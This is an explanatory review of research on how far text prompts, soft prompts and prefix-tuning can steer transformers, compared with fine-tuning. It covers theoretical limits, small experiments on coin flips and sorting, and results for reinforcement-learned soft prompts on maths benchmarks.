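Prompts of a fixed short length have a counting limit like the one for single tokens. There are fewer short prompts than long answers, so some answers can't be produced by any short prompt. However, most long strings of tokens are gibberish that nobody needs a prompt to produce.

Prompts much longer than the answer have the opposite problem. If such a prompt makes the model give a particular answer to one question, the model will give that answer nearly the same probability for any other question of the same length that ends in the same token. For ten such questions with ten different answers, the loss can't fall much below 2.3, the loss from guessing among the ten at random. The theorem proves only that such a length exists for each transformer, and for a trained model it could be far longer than any prompt people use.

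Prompts proportional in length to the answer can avoid both problems. Yu and colleagues prove this only for particular transformers and tasks, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for any given model.

#### How many examples a prompt needs

A prompt that works on the examples used to find it may fail on new ones. For prompts of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of T, tested on N examples, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the success rates on the examples and on new questions differ by at most

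(√(8 L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to the prompt's length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt needs about 176,000 examples to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points with 95% confidence, and a 200-token prompt needs about 1.7 million. Prompt searches normally use much less data than that, and the bound has to hold even for the worst possible model and task.

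They also show that the worst case can happen. In a transformer they construct, an 83-token prompt can fit 200 examples perfectly and still fail on at least 90% of all questions. Trained models are unlikely to fail this badly, but a long prompt tuned on a few dozen problems still needs checking on new ones.

#### The AIME test

Yu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with four open models on 90 AIME problems from 2023 to 2025. The short prompt was a request for a strict step-by-step proof. The medium prompt was a hint for the problem being solved, about a tenth as long as its solution, and the long prompt contained all 90 hints. The table shows how many problems each model solved in one attempt.

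| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short request | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| All 90 hints | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The hints work because they come from the answers. For one problem about logarithms, the hint gives the substitution to make, the resulting equations and what to compute, so the model receives a short form of the solution. Using a different hint for each problem also breaks the rule of one prompt per task.

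The long prompt did worse than the single hint, sometimes because the model followed a method meant for another problem. But it still beat no prompt by 18 to 42 problems, so the models were clearly using the question. The results for the short request exactly match those for no prompt for all four models, and again when each model gets ten attempts. This is odd, because random sampling alone should have changed some of those counts by a problem or two.

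### Why prompting can still be Turing complete

An earlier proof seems to contradict these limits. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed that a single transformer of finite size can compute any function a computer can compute, given the right text prompt. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input, which can be of any length.

They did this by building a transformer that interprets programs in a small language they invented. The language is for a machine with two endless tapes of zeros and ones, and its instructions move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction if the current digit has a certain value, or halt. The prompt is a program in this language, written using a set of 23 tokens. For example, a jump three instructions ahead is written as a token for the test, three plus signs and an end mark.

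The transformer carries out the program by writing down each step, and it looks back over those steps to work out what is on the tapes. It then writes the answer, which a simple routine extracts. A calculation that takes t steps on an ordinary Turing machine needs at most on the order of t log t written steps. Without writing the steps down, a transformer of this kind can't even work out whether a string has an odd number of ones.

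Yu and colleagues say there's no contradiction because Qiu and colleagues chose the transformer, while Yu and colleagues take it as given. That can't be the full explanation, because Yu and colleagues' theorem about polynomial prompts covers every transformer of the type they define, including one designed for the task.

The type of attention probably matters more. Qiu and colleagues assume that attention puts all its weight on the best match, however long the text is, and that the arithmetic is exact. Yu and colleagues use the softmax attention of real models, which gives every token some weight, so a long enough prompt can leave little for the question. For scoring, Qiu and colleagues extract the final answer from the written steps, while Yu and colleagues require the model to write the given text exactly.

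For a trained model, the Turing result shows only that prompting itself does not prevent the model from being general-purpose. Whether a particular model can run a program from its prompt depends on its training. When it can, the prompt supplies the method, much as the AIME hints did, and the model has to follow it accurately.

### Coin flips and Bayesian prediction

Genewein, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied prompting on models whose training data they knew exactly (*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, 2025). They trained small networks to predict the next flip in sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from a new coin, whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. One network was a transformer with a single attention layer, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads its input one item at a time.

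Theory says that a network that predicts such sequences as well as possible must act as a Bayesian predictor. In effect, it holds a probability for every possible coin and updates it after each flip:

P(coin | flips so far) ∝ P(flips so far | coin) × P(coin)

For these training data, the best prediction after k heads in n flips is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/2 before any flips and 1/8 after six tails. A text prompt is a run of flips placed before the real ones, and the network treats it as evidence. The prompt can shift probability between coins, but it can't raise the probability of a coin that had zero probability in training.

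#### One coin

The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The training data included such coins, so a long enough text prompt should work. Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 prompts of six flips, and none did as well as a predictor given the true 20% probability. A soft prompt of six vectors matched that predictor on both networks, as did most of the methods that change the weights. The researchers tuned the soft prompt on sequences of 50 flips, and it still predicted well on sequences of up to 200.

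The paper gives the losses only as curves, but they can be calculated for an ideal Bayesian predictor. Without a prompt, its extra loss over 50 flips, compared with a predictor that knows the coin, is about 1.5. This means it gives the actual flips a probability about 4.5 times lower than the predictor that knows the coin does. The best six-flip prompt, one head and five tails, cuts the extra loss to about 0.6, which makes the probability about 1.8 times lower. A prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads would bring the extra loss below 0.1. A long enough text prompt can therefore bring the predictor as close as anyone likes to one that knows the coin, but this takes many more than six tokens.

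#### Two coins

The second target was a mixture in which each sequence came from one of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with 80%, and the network had to infer which. No prompt of either kind reached the best possible score. The soft prompt came closest, and lengthening it from 6 to 25 vectors hardly helped. Full fine-tuning succeeded on both networks, as did LoRA on the transformer.

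| Target | Text prompt (6 flips) | Soft prompt | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin, 20% heads | falls short | matches the best possible | most methods match it |
| One of two coins, 20% or 80% heads | falls short | improves, but falls short | full fine-tuning and LoRA match it |

With the mixture of two coins, the network draws the wrong conclusion from mixed evidence. After six heads and four tails, someone who knows there are only two coins should be fairly sure of the 80% coin and predict heads with probability 0.76. The network trained on all coins predicts 0.58, because a coin near 60% fits the flips best. To fix this, a prompt would have to concentrate the network's probability on two separate coins, with nothing in between. But the network starts from an even spread over all coins, and from there any run of flips produces a single peak.

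Genewein and colleagues point out exceptions, such as when the training data already came from just two coins. The theory doesn't strictly cover soft prompts, since they don't correspond to any sequence of flips, but they hit the same limit on this target.

#### The best prompt may look wrong

The best text prompt is often not a typical sample of the target, although the single-coin case might suggest it is. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, found this by searching every prompt up to a set length. In one example, the training data came from two coins, with 20% and 70% heads, and the target was the 70% coin. The best prompt was all heads, because five heads in a row leave an ideal predictor 99.8% sure of the 70% coin, while three heads and two tails leave it only 86% sure. Someone who didn't know about the 20% coin would have no reason to try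 an all-heads prompt.

Solved examples can mislead in the same way. In a second experiment, networks learned to choose between two slot machines from records of players of mixed skill. They earned less with prompts that showed an expert's moves than with the best prompt, and less than with a hand-written one that contained no exploration.

Even exhaustive search often picked the wrong prompt, because many prompts score almost the same on a finite set of examples. Wenliang and colleagues ran a similar test on language models with film reviews, using candidate prompts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They needed about 1,700 reviews to identify the best candidate half the time, while prompt searches typically use around 200 examples. A near-best prompt performs almost as well, but it's risky to read much into why one wording scored highest.

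#### Untrained networks and large models

Genewein and colleagues also tried soft prompts on an untrained transformer. With only six vectors, it came close to the best possible predictions, both for the two-coin mixture and for coins of every kind. Its predictions got worse quickly after 50 flips, the length used for tuning. The same method did almost nothing for an untrained LSTM. The transformer result is the experimental counterpart of Hsu and Lai's theorem, and it needed far fewer vectors than might be expected. Researchers should therefore check a good soft-prompt score on longer or different problems before crediting the frozen model with the skill.

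It's harder to apply the Bayesian view to a large language model, because nobody can list the tasks in its training data. A coin with an unfamiliar bias is hardly a new task for a network trained on all the biases around it, but it's unclear whether a new kind of proof would be. Genewein and colleagues show that a predictor trained on every computable pattern could be prompted towards any of them, though perhaps only with a very long prompt. The mixture result suggests that one prompt may not suit every problem in a benchmark that contains many kinds. For coins, Wenliang and colleagues suggest using several prompts, each aimed at one coin, and combining the predictions.

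## What a learned prefix cannot change: the attention argument and the sorting experiment

The counting argument limits text prompts but not learned vectors. Petrov and colleagues found a limit that applies to both, which comes from the arithmetic of a single attention layer and holds whatever the model's weights are. They derived it for prefix-tuning, the most flexible prompting method. Any text prompt or soft prompt placed before the question is equivalent to a prefix made of the vectors the model computes at the prompt's positions in each layer, so a prompt can't do anything that a prefix can't.

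### What a prefix does inside one layer

Suppose the last token of a question draws information from three tokens. For each of the three, the layer computes the dot product of the last token's query and that token's key, then takes the exponential of the result. It divides each exponential by the sum of all three to get weights that add up to one. If the exponentials are 6, 3 and 1, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

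Now put one learned vector in front of the question, and suppose its exponential is 10. The other three stay at 6, 3 and 1, because they depend only on the question's own tokens and the frozen matrices. But the total doubles to 20, so the weights on the question's tokens fall to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the prefix takes the other half. In general:

new weight on a token = old weight × (1 − weight on the prefix)

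Another prefix might take 10% or 99% of the attention, but the first token would still get twice the weight of the second and six times the weight of the third.

The layer's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. If w is the weight on the prefix and v is the prefix's value vector, then

new output = w × v + (1 − w) × old output

In an invented example with two numbers per vector, v is (−1, 2) and the old output is (0.7, 0.4). If w is 0.5, the new output is (−0.15, 1.2). For another question, the old output might be (0.2, 0.9) and the prefix's weight only 0.2, which makes the new output (−0.04, 1.12). Both outputs move towards v, which the prefix sets, and the question affects only how far they move. Petrov and colleagues checked this on the first layer of LLaMA. The prefix left the proportions of attention over the content unchanged and pulled the output in a constant direction.

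Fine-tuning has no such restriction. Changing the query and key matrices changes the scores, so the exponentials 6, 3 and 1 could become 1, 3 and 6, and the last token would then attend mostly to the token it used to attend to least. Changing the value matrix alters what each token contributes.

In principle, a prefix of 20 vectors can do more, because it pulls the output towards a mix of 20 value vectors and the question could influence the mix. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention was spread over the prefix vectors in almost the same way whatever the input was, so the extra vectors added little variety. They suspect that it is hard for one vector both to attract attention through its key and to supply a useful value. *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence against this. In its image and language experiments,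 prefixes whose keys and values were computed from the same smaller set of numbers, as in Li and Liang's helper network, did better than prefixes whose keys and values were learned separately.

### Sorting up and sorting down

To see whether the restriction stops a model from learning a task, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits from 0 to 7 into ascending order. It got 91% of sequences completely right. They then tried to teach it descending order. Averaged over ten runs, full fine-tuning reached 85% and a prefix of one vector reached 0%.

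The attention weights fit the derivation. The original model attended to the smallest digits first and then to larger ones, and fine-tuning reversed this order. With the prefix, the model kept attending to the zeros. Given the digits 2 6 0 1 4 6 3 0 1 2, the fine-tuned model began its answer 6 6 4 3 2 2 1 1 0, while the prefix-tuned model began 0 0 0 1 3 3 3 3 3. The prefix also stopped the model from sorting in ascending order, but removing it restores that ability because the weights had not changed. The fine-tuned model also scored 0% on ascending order, but its weights had changed, so this could not be undone by removing a prefix.

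Petrov and colleagues ran further tests on small models that had learned four tasks in equal shares: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every digit and adding two. The input did not specify the task. The table shows the percentage of sequences that were completely right.

| What the model had learned | Task to adapt it to | Before | With a prefix | With trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
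| Sorting up | Sort down | 0 | 0 | 85 (full fine-tuning) |
| Four tasks, one layer | Sort up | 25 | 95 | – |
| | Sort down | 25 | 90 | – |
| | Add one | 24 | 95 | – |
| | Add two | 22 | 98 | – |
| Four tasks, deeper model | Sort up, then add one | 0 | 93 | – |
| | Count equal digits | 0 | 0 to 1 | 92 (LoRA) |

In the one-layer model, a single vector added about 70 points on every task without adding a new skill. The model could already do all four tasks, but without the prefix it had no indication of which one was wanted. One of its four heads attended to small digits first, another to large digits first, and the other two went through the digits in order. Petrov and colleagues think the attention layer computes all four answers in parallel, in different parts of the hidden state, and the prefix shifts the next part of the network towards one of them. In plots of two of the hidden state's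 dimensions, the points for each prefix formed a cluster, while the points without a prefix showed no relation to the task.

The deeper model is a better test of whether a prefix can add something. With a prefix of 12 vectors, it learned to sort upwards and then add one, a combination absent from its pretraining. It failed to learn to replace each digit with the number of times that digit occurs, so that 3 0 0 1 becomes 1 2 2 1. That task isn't hard in itself, since a transformer with two layers and two heads can do it exactly. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes can bring out and combine skills a model already has, but may not be able to teach a skill that needs new attention patterns.

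On the counting task, LoRA at rank 1 reached 92% with exactly as many trained numbers as the 12-vector prefix, which also rules out too few trained numbers as the explanation for the prefix's failure. Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA only to the feed-forward layers, leaving the query, key and value matrices unchanged. The model therefore learned the task without any direct change to how attention works, so the prefix's inability to change the proportions of attention can't be the whole reason it failed. A more likely reason is that the prefix adds much the same vector everywhere, while LoRA's change depends on each token's content and so gives later layers different information about different tokens.

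The experiments are very small, as Petrov and colleagues say. A one-vector prefix is also a weak baseline to compare with full fine-tuning, and they don't report results for a longer prefix on descending order. The derivation shows what the layer can't do with a prefix, and the experiment shows that training did not overcome this limit. Neither rules out a prefix that would make the model sort in descending order.

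### More than one layer

The derivation is exact for one layer whose inputs stay the same. In a deeper model, only the first layer meets that condition, because prefixes at earlier layers change the hidden states that each later layer receives.

Petrov and colleagues worked out what happens in the second layer if nothing but attention lies between the two. Let t_i be the first layer's output at position i without a prefix, w_i the weight that position i gives to the prefix, and H the second layer's frozen query and key matrices multiplied together. The second layer's score between positions i and j, before the exponential, is then proportional to

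w_i w_j (v · Hv) + w_j (1 − w_i)(t_i · Hv) + w_i (1 − w_j)(v · Ht_j) + (1 − w_i)(1 − w_j)(t_i · Ht_j)

Without a prefix, only t_i · Ht_j would remain. The third term matters most because it can raise some tokens' scores more than others. Suppose tokens A and B score 2 and 1 without a prefix, so A gets 73% of the attention and B gets 27%. Now suppose every position gives half of its attention to a prefix, and v · Ht is 0 for A and 3 for B. Leaving out the parts that are the same for both, the new scores are 0.5 and 1, and B gets 62%. So a prefix can reverse which token gets more attention, though not in its own layer.

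Fine-tuning still has more freedom than a prefix, because it can change H and so create a new match between particular pairs of tokens. The prefix term that raised B's score raises it for every position that attends to the prefix. Petrov and colleagues describe each extra term as depending on only one position. That is slightly too strict, since w_i and w_j also vary with the tokens, but a prefix can still change the interactions between pairs much less than fine-tuning can. Their formula also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which could turn a constant shift into something more complicated. A real model has dozens of feed-forward layers, so the two-layer calculation gives little evidence of how much a prefix can achieve there.

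This may be why the wording of the conclusion varies. The abstract of the published paper calls soft prompts and prefixes "potentially less expressive than full fine-tuning", while parts of the main text still call fine-tuning "strictly more powerful". The abstract describes the results more accurately.

### Vectors placed after the question

The position of a soft prompt matters because each token in these language models attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A soft prompt placed before the question can't attend to it, so the prompt's hidden states are the same for every question at every layer. If the soft prompt comes after the question, its vectors start out the same but gather information from the question from the first layer on. By the second layer they differ between questions, so they no longer pull the output towards a fixed vector.

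Petrov and colleagues acknowledge this exception and leave open whether soft prompts are more expressive in that position. The exception doesn't apply to vectors trained separately at every layer, since those stay fixed wherever they are placed. The derivation therefore still covers the setup in which Li and Liang found that vectors between the input and the output did worse than a prefix. Creo and colleagues put their ten vectors for recalling facts after the question, where the model would write out its reasoning, so the argument about a fixed pull doesn't apply to them beyond the first layer.

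### Prefixes that can approximate anything

The same three researchers, Petrov, Torr and Bibi, then published a result that seems to point the other way. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) proves that a single attention head with suitable frozen weights can approximate any continuous function of one input vector if the prefix is long enough. The input has to lie on a sphere, meaning that all input vectors have the same length. The normalisation layers in modern transformers do something similar, so this restriction is less artificial than it sounds.

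As in the theorem by Hsu and Lai, each learned vector stores one point of the function, and the head averages the stored values with much more weight on the nearest. For example, a circle might have the value 0 stored at 0 degrees and 10 at 90 degrees. For an input at 30 degrees, a head with a moderate sharpness setting of 5 gives the nearer point 86% of the weight and returns about 1.4. With the setting at 20, it returns almost exactly 0. If the true value at 30 degrees is 4, both answers are too low, and storing more points nearby would reduce the error. A longer prefix therefore improves accuracy without any change to the model.

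The function applies to each token on its own. To let the output depend on a whole sequence of T tokens, the construction uses a transformer with T + 2 layers. Two layers compress the input into one number, and each of the other T layers turns that number into the output for one position.

This doesn't contradict the earlier derivation, because the construction relies on how the input attends to the prefix and never requires the question's tokens to attend to each other differently. With many prefix vectors, the input determines which of them dominate, so the prefix can pull toward a different point for each input. The trained prefixes in the earlier study made almost no use of this flexibility.

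In his Oxford thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), Petrov writes that he set out to show a fundamental limit on prompting but eventually proved himself wrong. He looked for two functions that no single transformer could compute with different prompts, and found none. He concludes that prompting can be as expressive as retraining in the functions it can represent. This depends on the transformer having the right weights.

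The prefix may also have to be extremely long. In the smallest case the theorem covers, where inputs have nine numbers, halving the error multiplies the prefix length that the theorem guarantees is enough by about 2 to the power 378, a number with 114 digits. For a transformer with trainable weights, the number of parameters grows by a factor of about 256. Petrov and colleagues say that their bound may not be tight, and the later theorem by Hsu and Lai suggests it isn't, since its prompts for random networks reach the best possible rate for this kind of estimate. Hsu and Lai still found a trade-off between the size of the learned numbers, the length of the prompt and the model's hidden size.

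### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Before either of those papers, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues had proved a positive and a negative result in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023). For the positive result, they rounded all inputs and outputs to a grid, so that only finitely many functions were possible. They gave each function its own soft prompt and designed a transformer that looks up the right answer for every combination of prompt and input. The number of functions grows extremely fast. If the input is two numbers, each rounded to one decimal place, there are 100 possible inputs and 100 to the power 100 functions. Greater accuracy also requires a new, deeper transformer. Petrov objects in his thesis that such a model has in effect memorised every function in advance.

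The negative result is about a given transformer with one layer. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues showed how to construct two training examples that no soft prompt of any length can make the layer reproduce:

1. Both examples end in the same token but have a different token before it, and the correct output for the last token is different in each.
2. The last token has the same query in both examples, so it draws the same mix of values from the soft prompt. The prompt can therefore only push the output in one direction, though perhaps by different amounts.
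3. The researchers choose the other token in each example so that the two outputs need pushes in incompatible directions. If one needs a push somewhere between east and south and the other needs one between north and west, no single direction will do.

Changing the weights of the feed-forward layer solves the problem easily, because that layer receives different inputs in the two examples. An experiment with three such datasets and vectors of ten numbers confirmed this. Beyond a certain length, adding more soft vectors did not reduce the error, while fine-tuning the feed-forward layer and LoRA at rank 2 each brought it to almost zero.

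The theorem assumes that the query, key and value matrices have full rank, meaning that they lose no information, and that the vectors have enough dimensions for incompatible directions to exist. It also requires the layer to reproduce a specific output vector exactly. A language model only has to give the right token the highest probability, so a prompt that misses the exact vector may still produce the right answer.

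Their comparison with LoRA is less conclusive than the two-example result. For a one-layer transformer, they constructed datasets of n examples that need at least n soft vectors, provided n is smaller than the vector size d. That is n × d trained numbers, or 409,600 for 100 examples in a model with a hidden size of 4,096. They also proved that LoRA can memorise n examples with a number of parameters proportional to n × d. Since both amounts grow at the same rate, the theorems don't show that LoRA needs fewer parameters, although the researchers suggest that prompts may need many more than the minimum. Hu and colleagues (2024) proved a higher lower bound for a transformer with one layer and one head, where the number of soft vectors needed to memorise any dataset grows exponentially with the required precision. They also proved that soft prompts on this kind of transformer can approximate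 any reasonably smooth function of a sequence, though doing so can be very inefficient.

For deeper models, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues have only a conditional result. If every attention and feed-forward block shrinks the differences between its inputs, two different inputs can never lead to exactly the same output, so a soft prompt can't fit a dataset where two questions share one output vector. Whether the condition holds depends partly on how large the prompt's numbers are, so a prompt with larger numbers might avoid this limit. When they trained a soft prompt for LLaMA-7B on RTE, a SuperGLUE task, its numbers grew steadily larger until the loss stopped falling. This fits their explanation, but Petrov and colleagues explain large prompt vectors differently. In their construction, the prefix stores a sharpness setting, which must be higher for functions that change sharply.

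### What the results assume about a trained model

The results differ mainly in which weights they cover.

| Result | Weights | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention derivation (Petrov and colleagues) | any | a prefix can't change the proportions of attention over the content | changes in later layers |
| Two examples (Wang and colleagues) | any that meet the conditions | no soft prompt fits both | deeper models, and answers that are right without an exact match |
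| Lookup table (Wang and colleagues) | designed for a chosen precision | some soft prompt approximates any smooth function | whether training would produce such weights |
| Stored points (Petrov and colleagues) | designed once, for any precision | some prefix approximates any continuous function | whether training would produce such weights |
| Kernel regression (Hsu and Lai) | random | some soft prompt approximates any fairly smooth function | trained weights and language |

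These results do not establish what a prefix can do for a large trained model. Petrov and colleagues think training on real data is very unlikely to produce the weights in their construction for whole sequences, though they find a head that processes one token at a time more plausible. They suggest that prefixes work in practice by changing how the model processes individual tokens, much as fine-tuning only the feed-forward layers would, while the attention patterns from training still move information between tokens. If so, a prefix can teach a new task as long as the task needs no new attention patterns. This fits their sorting and counting results but remains a hypothesis.

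The most relevant counterexample is the untrained transformer that Genewein and colleagues steered with six soft vectors, because nobody had designed its weights and it had no skills to bring out. But its task was to predict coin flips, which is far simpler than solving a maths problem.

In their earlier paper, Petrov and colleagues also predicted that prompting would fail to make large models translate into a language they had never seen, even with many example translations in the prompt. In his thesis, Petrov cites a test on Kalamang, a language with a single published grammar book, in which large commercial models came close to human performance when they had parts of the book in the prompt. A later study found that the models had relied on the book's example translations and made little use of its grammar explanations. This still counts against the prediction, which was that example translations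 would not be enough.

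## Soft prompts trained by reinforcement learning against full fine-tuning on maths

Theorems about prefixes mostly cover networks with one layer or hand-designed weights, so only an experiment can settle how far soft prompts improve a large trained model on maths. Xu and colleagues ran one on three open models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions, while Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base had only been trained to predict text. On each model they compared written instructions, soft prompts trained by GRPO, and GRPO on all the weights. Full GRPO always had the highest average accuracy, but soft prompts sometimes matched it on the chance of solving a problem within four attempts.

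### How IMAX trains the soft prompts

Xu and colleagues apply the GRPO update to the soft prompts and leave the weights frozen. They train several soft prompts at once to encourage the model to try different ways of solving a problem. The soft prompts could all drift towards the same style of answer, so their method, IMAX (information-maximizing augmented exploration), adds a small reward to keep them different.

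OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 wrote eight problem-solving strategies, and the main experiments use two of them. One is to introduce variables, write down the equations and solve them symbolically. The other is to split the problem into cases that cover every possibility and solve each case. The embeddings of these instructions are the starting values of two soft prompts with 32 vectors each. At a hidden size of 4,096, the two prompts have 262,144 trainable numbers in total.

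Each training step then goes like this:

1. The frozen model writes a group of answers to a problem with each soft prompt, and a checker marks every answer 1 or 0.
2. A classifier learns to predict which soft prompt produced each answer. It sees the problem and the answer but not the soft prompt, and it consists of one small trained layer on top of the frozen model.
3. Each answer's reward is its mark plus 0.01 × ln q, where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the soft prompt that really produced the answer.
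4. GRPO updates the soft prompts with these rewards, comparing each answer only with others from the same soft prompt.

The added term is a penalty because ln q is never above zero. If the classifier can't tell the two soft prompts apart, q is 0.5 and the answer loses 0.007. The answer loses only 0.0005 if the classifier attributes it to the right soft prompt with 95% confidence, and 0.03 if the classifier attributes it to the wrong one with the same confidence.

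The formula comes from mutual information, which measures how much an answer reveals about the soft prompt behind it:

I(Z; Y | X) = H(Z) − H(Z | X, Y)

Here X is the problem, Y the answer, Z the soft prompt, and H the uncertainty (entropy). With two equally likely soft prompts, H(Z) is ln 2, or 0.69. The second term depends on the true probability that each soft prompt produced the answer, which is hard to compute, so the classifier's estimate, q, replaces it. On average, ln q is no higher than the log of the true probability, so 0.69 plus the average of ln q never exceeds the real mutual information. A classifier that is always 90% confident, and right 90% of the time, gives a lower bound of 0.37.

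The classifier's part of the reward has a weight of only 0.01, so it has little effect in a group with both right and wrong answers, where the marks differ by 1. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny when all the marks are the same. Suppose all four answers from one soft prompt are wrong, and the classifier gives them q values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. By the published formulas, their scores are +1.20, +0.69, −0.55 and −1.34, as large as if some of the answers had been right. IMAX therefore reinforces easily recognised wrong answers on problems that the model always fails. On problems that the model always solves, IMAX reinforces easily recognised right answers, which does no harm.

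How often a group gets mixed marks depends on its size, which Xu and colleagues give as four in their main text and two in their table of settings. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, a group of four gets mixed marks 59% of the time and a group of two 32%.

### Results on MATH-500

They trained on the 7,500 problems of MATH for 300 steps, with answers of at most 2,048 tokens. At test time the model wrote four answers per problem, two with each soft prompt. The table's last two columns give the share of full GRPO's gain that the soft prompts recovered, without and with the extra reward.

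| Model | Measure | Frozen model alone | Text strategies | Soft prompts, GRPO | Soft prompts, IMAX | Full GRPO | Share, GRPO | Share, IMAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Avg@4 | 32.85 | 34.35 | 34.80 | 42.30 | 47.55 | 13% | 64% |
| | Pass@4 | 49.60 | 50.20 | 49.40 | 60.00 | 60.20 | −2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B | Avg@4 | 30.00 | 27.50 | 43.45 | 50.45 | 59.80 | 45% | 69% |
| | Pass@4 | 52.00 | 51.20 | 57.60 | 69.20 | 69.20 | 33% | 100% |
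| Qwen3-8B | Avg@4 | 33.65 | 33.60 | 40.20 | 41.00 | 65.30 | 21% | 23% |
| | Pass@4 | 58.60 | 59.80 | 66.40 | 67.20 | 74.20 | 50% | 55% |

Each score has a standard error of about two points. The written strategies made no clear difference on any model, but they were generic advice and nobody searched for better wording. Training vectors that started from the same words raised average accuracy by up to 23 points.

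The share falls further on harder tests. On GSM8K, IMAX recovered 68%, 61% and 41% of the gain in Avg@4, from the smallest model to the largest. On Minerva, it recovered 63%, 13% and 9%. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, Qwen3-8B averaged 16.7% in both years after full GRPO. With IMAX, it scored 3.3% in both years, no better than the frozen model, which scored 4.2% in 2024 and 3.3% in 2025.

The paper also has results for AMC, another maths competition, but they are unusable because its text and tables disagree. Xu and colleagues write that soft prompts raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's Pass@4 on AMC from a base of 46.04 to 69.22, but in their tables 46.04 is the score after full GRPO and the base score is 68.22.

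According to the abstract, IMAX "consistently improves reasoning performance over standard RLVR" (reinforcement learning with checkable answers). On MATH-500, it does so only against soft prompts trained without the extra reward. The paper also reports gains of up to 11.60 points in Pass@4 and 10.57 in Avg@4. The Pass@4 figure comes from Qwen3-4B in the table. The Avg@4 figure doesn't match any comparison between IMAX and the same training without the extra reward, where the largest gain on any benchmark is 8.1 points.

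The low starting scores are a bigger problem, and not only for Qwen3-4B. With a different prompt and longer answers, Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base before any training, 35 points above Xu and colleagues' soft-prompted model. The frozen model can therefore do much that these soft prompts failed to bring out. This makes both the 23% share and the 69% for Qwen3-4B weak evidence of how much soft prompts can do in general.

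### What the training recipe contributes

Xu and colleagues also varied the recipe for the smallest model. The table shows those runs and the plain GRPO run from the main experiment.

| Soft prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K, Avg@4 | MATH-500, Avg@4 | MATH-500, Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on solutions | 58.4 | 28.5 | 54.8 |
| GRPO, two soft prompts | 66.9 | 34.8 | 49.4 |
| IMAX, one soft prompt | 64.3 | 40.3 | 58.6 |
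| IMAX, two soft prompts | 67.4 | 42.3 | 60.0 |
| IMAX, four soft prompts | 68.2 | 41.6 | 58.4 |

Soft prompts trained by reinforcement learning scored 14 points higher in Avg@4 on MATH-500 than those trained by supervised learning. With the supervised prompts, the model's average accuracy fell below the frozen model's 32.9, although its Pass@4 rose by five points.

Increasing the number of soft prompts from one to four barely changed the score on MATH-500. The GSM8K score rose by about four points, but the runs with more soft prompts also generated more answers to learn from, because the group size stayed the same.

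The run with one soft prompt raises doubts about the extra reward. If the classifier has only one soft prompt to choose from, q is always 1 and the penalty is always zero, so IMAX reduces to plain GRPO. This run scored 40.3 on MATH-500, well above the 34.8 from two soft prompts with plain GRPO and close to the full method's 42.3. Much of IMAX's lead on this model could therefore come from an unlucky plain GRPO run. The reported standard errors cover only the choice of test problems, not variation between training runs. The extra reward did raise both measures on MATH-500 for all three models, both with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. But half of the six gains in Avg@4 were about one point or less.

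IMAX took between a sixth and a third of the GPU-hours that full GRPO did. Its classifier accounts for most of the extra time over plain soft-prompt training. For Qwen3-4B, the soft prompts gained two to four times as many points per GPU-hour as full GRPO. For Qwen3-8B, full GRPO gained 4.3 times as many points in total, so the two methods gained about the same number of points per GPU-hour.

### Why Pass@4 recovers more than Avg@4

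Qwen3-4B solved 69.2% of the problems at least once in four attempts, both with IMAX and after full GRPO. On the problems it solved, it averaged 2.9 correct attempts out of four with IMAX and 3.5 after full GRPO (four times Avg@4 divided by Pass@4). The frozen model solved fewer problems and averaged 2.3 correct attempts on those.

For Qwen3-8B, the figures are 2.3 for the frozen model, 2.4 with IMAX and 3.5 after full GRPO. The soft prompts let the model occasionally solve some additional problems but barely improved its reliability. Most of full GRPO's gain came from better reliability, which raises Avg@4 but not Pass@4.

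Training that makes a model more reliable can also reduce the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, and training moves these chances to 100% and zero. Its average accuracy rises from 26% to 50%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both at least once, while the trained model could solve only one.

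### Loss of diversity under reinforcement learning

Zhang, Lu and colleagues drew 16 answers per AIME problem from Qwen3-4B-Base and compared the first 300 characters of each. The base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, and the model trained by GRPO only 3.2. The trained model led by 9.5 points with one attempt per problem and by 4.6 points with 128. At 256 attempts the two were about level, at 61.4% and 61.6%.

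Yue and colleagues found that Pass@256 kept falling during training as accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. Generating 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped a little, but the base model still eventually overtook the trained one.

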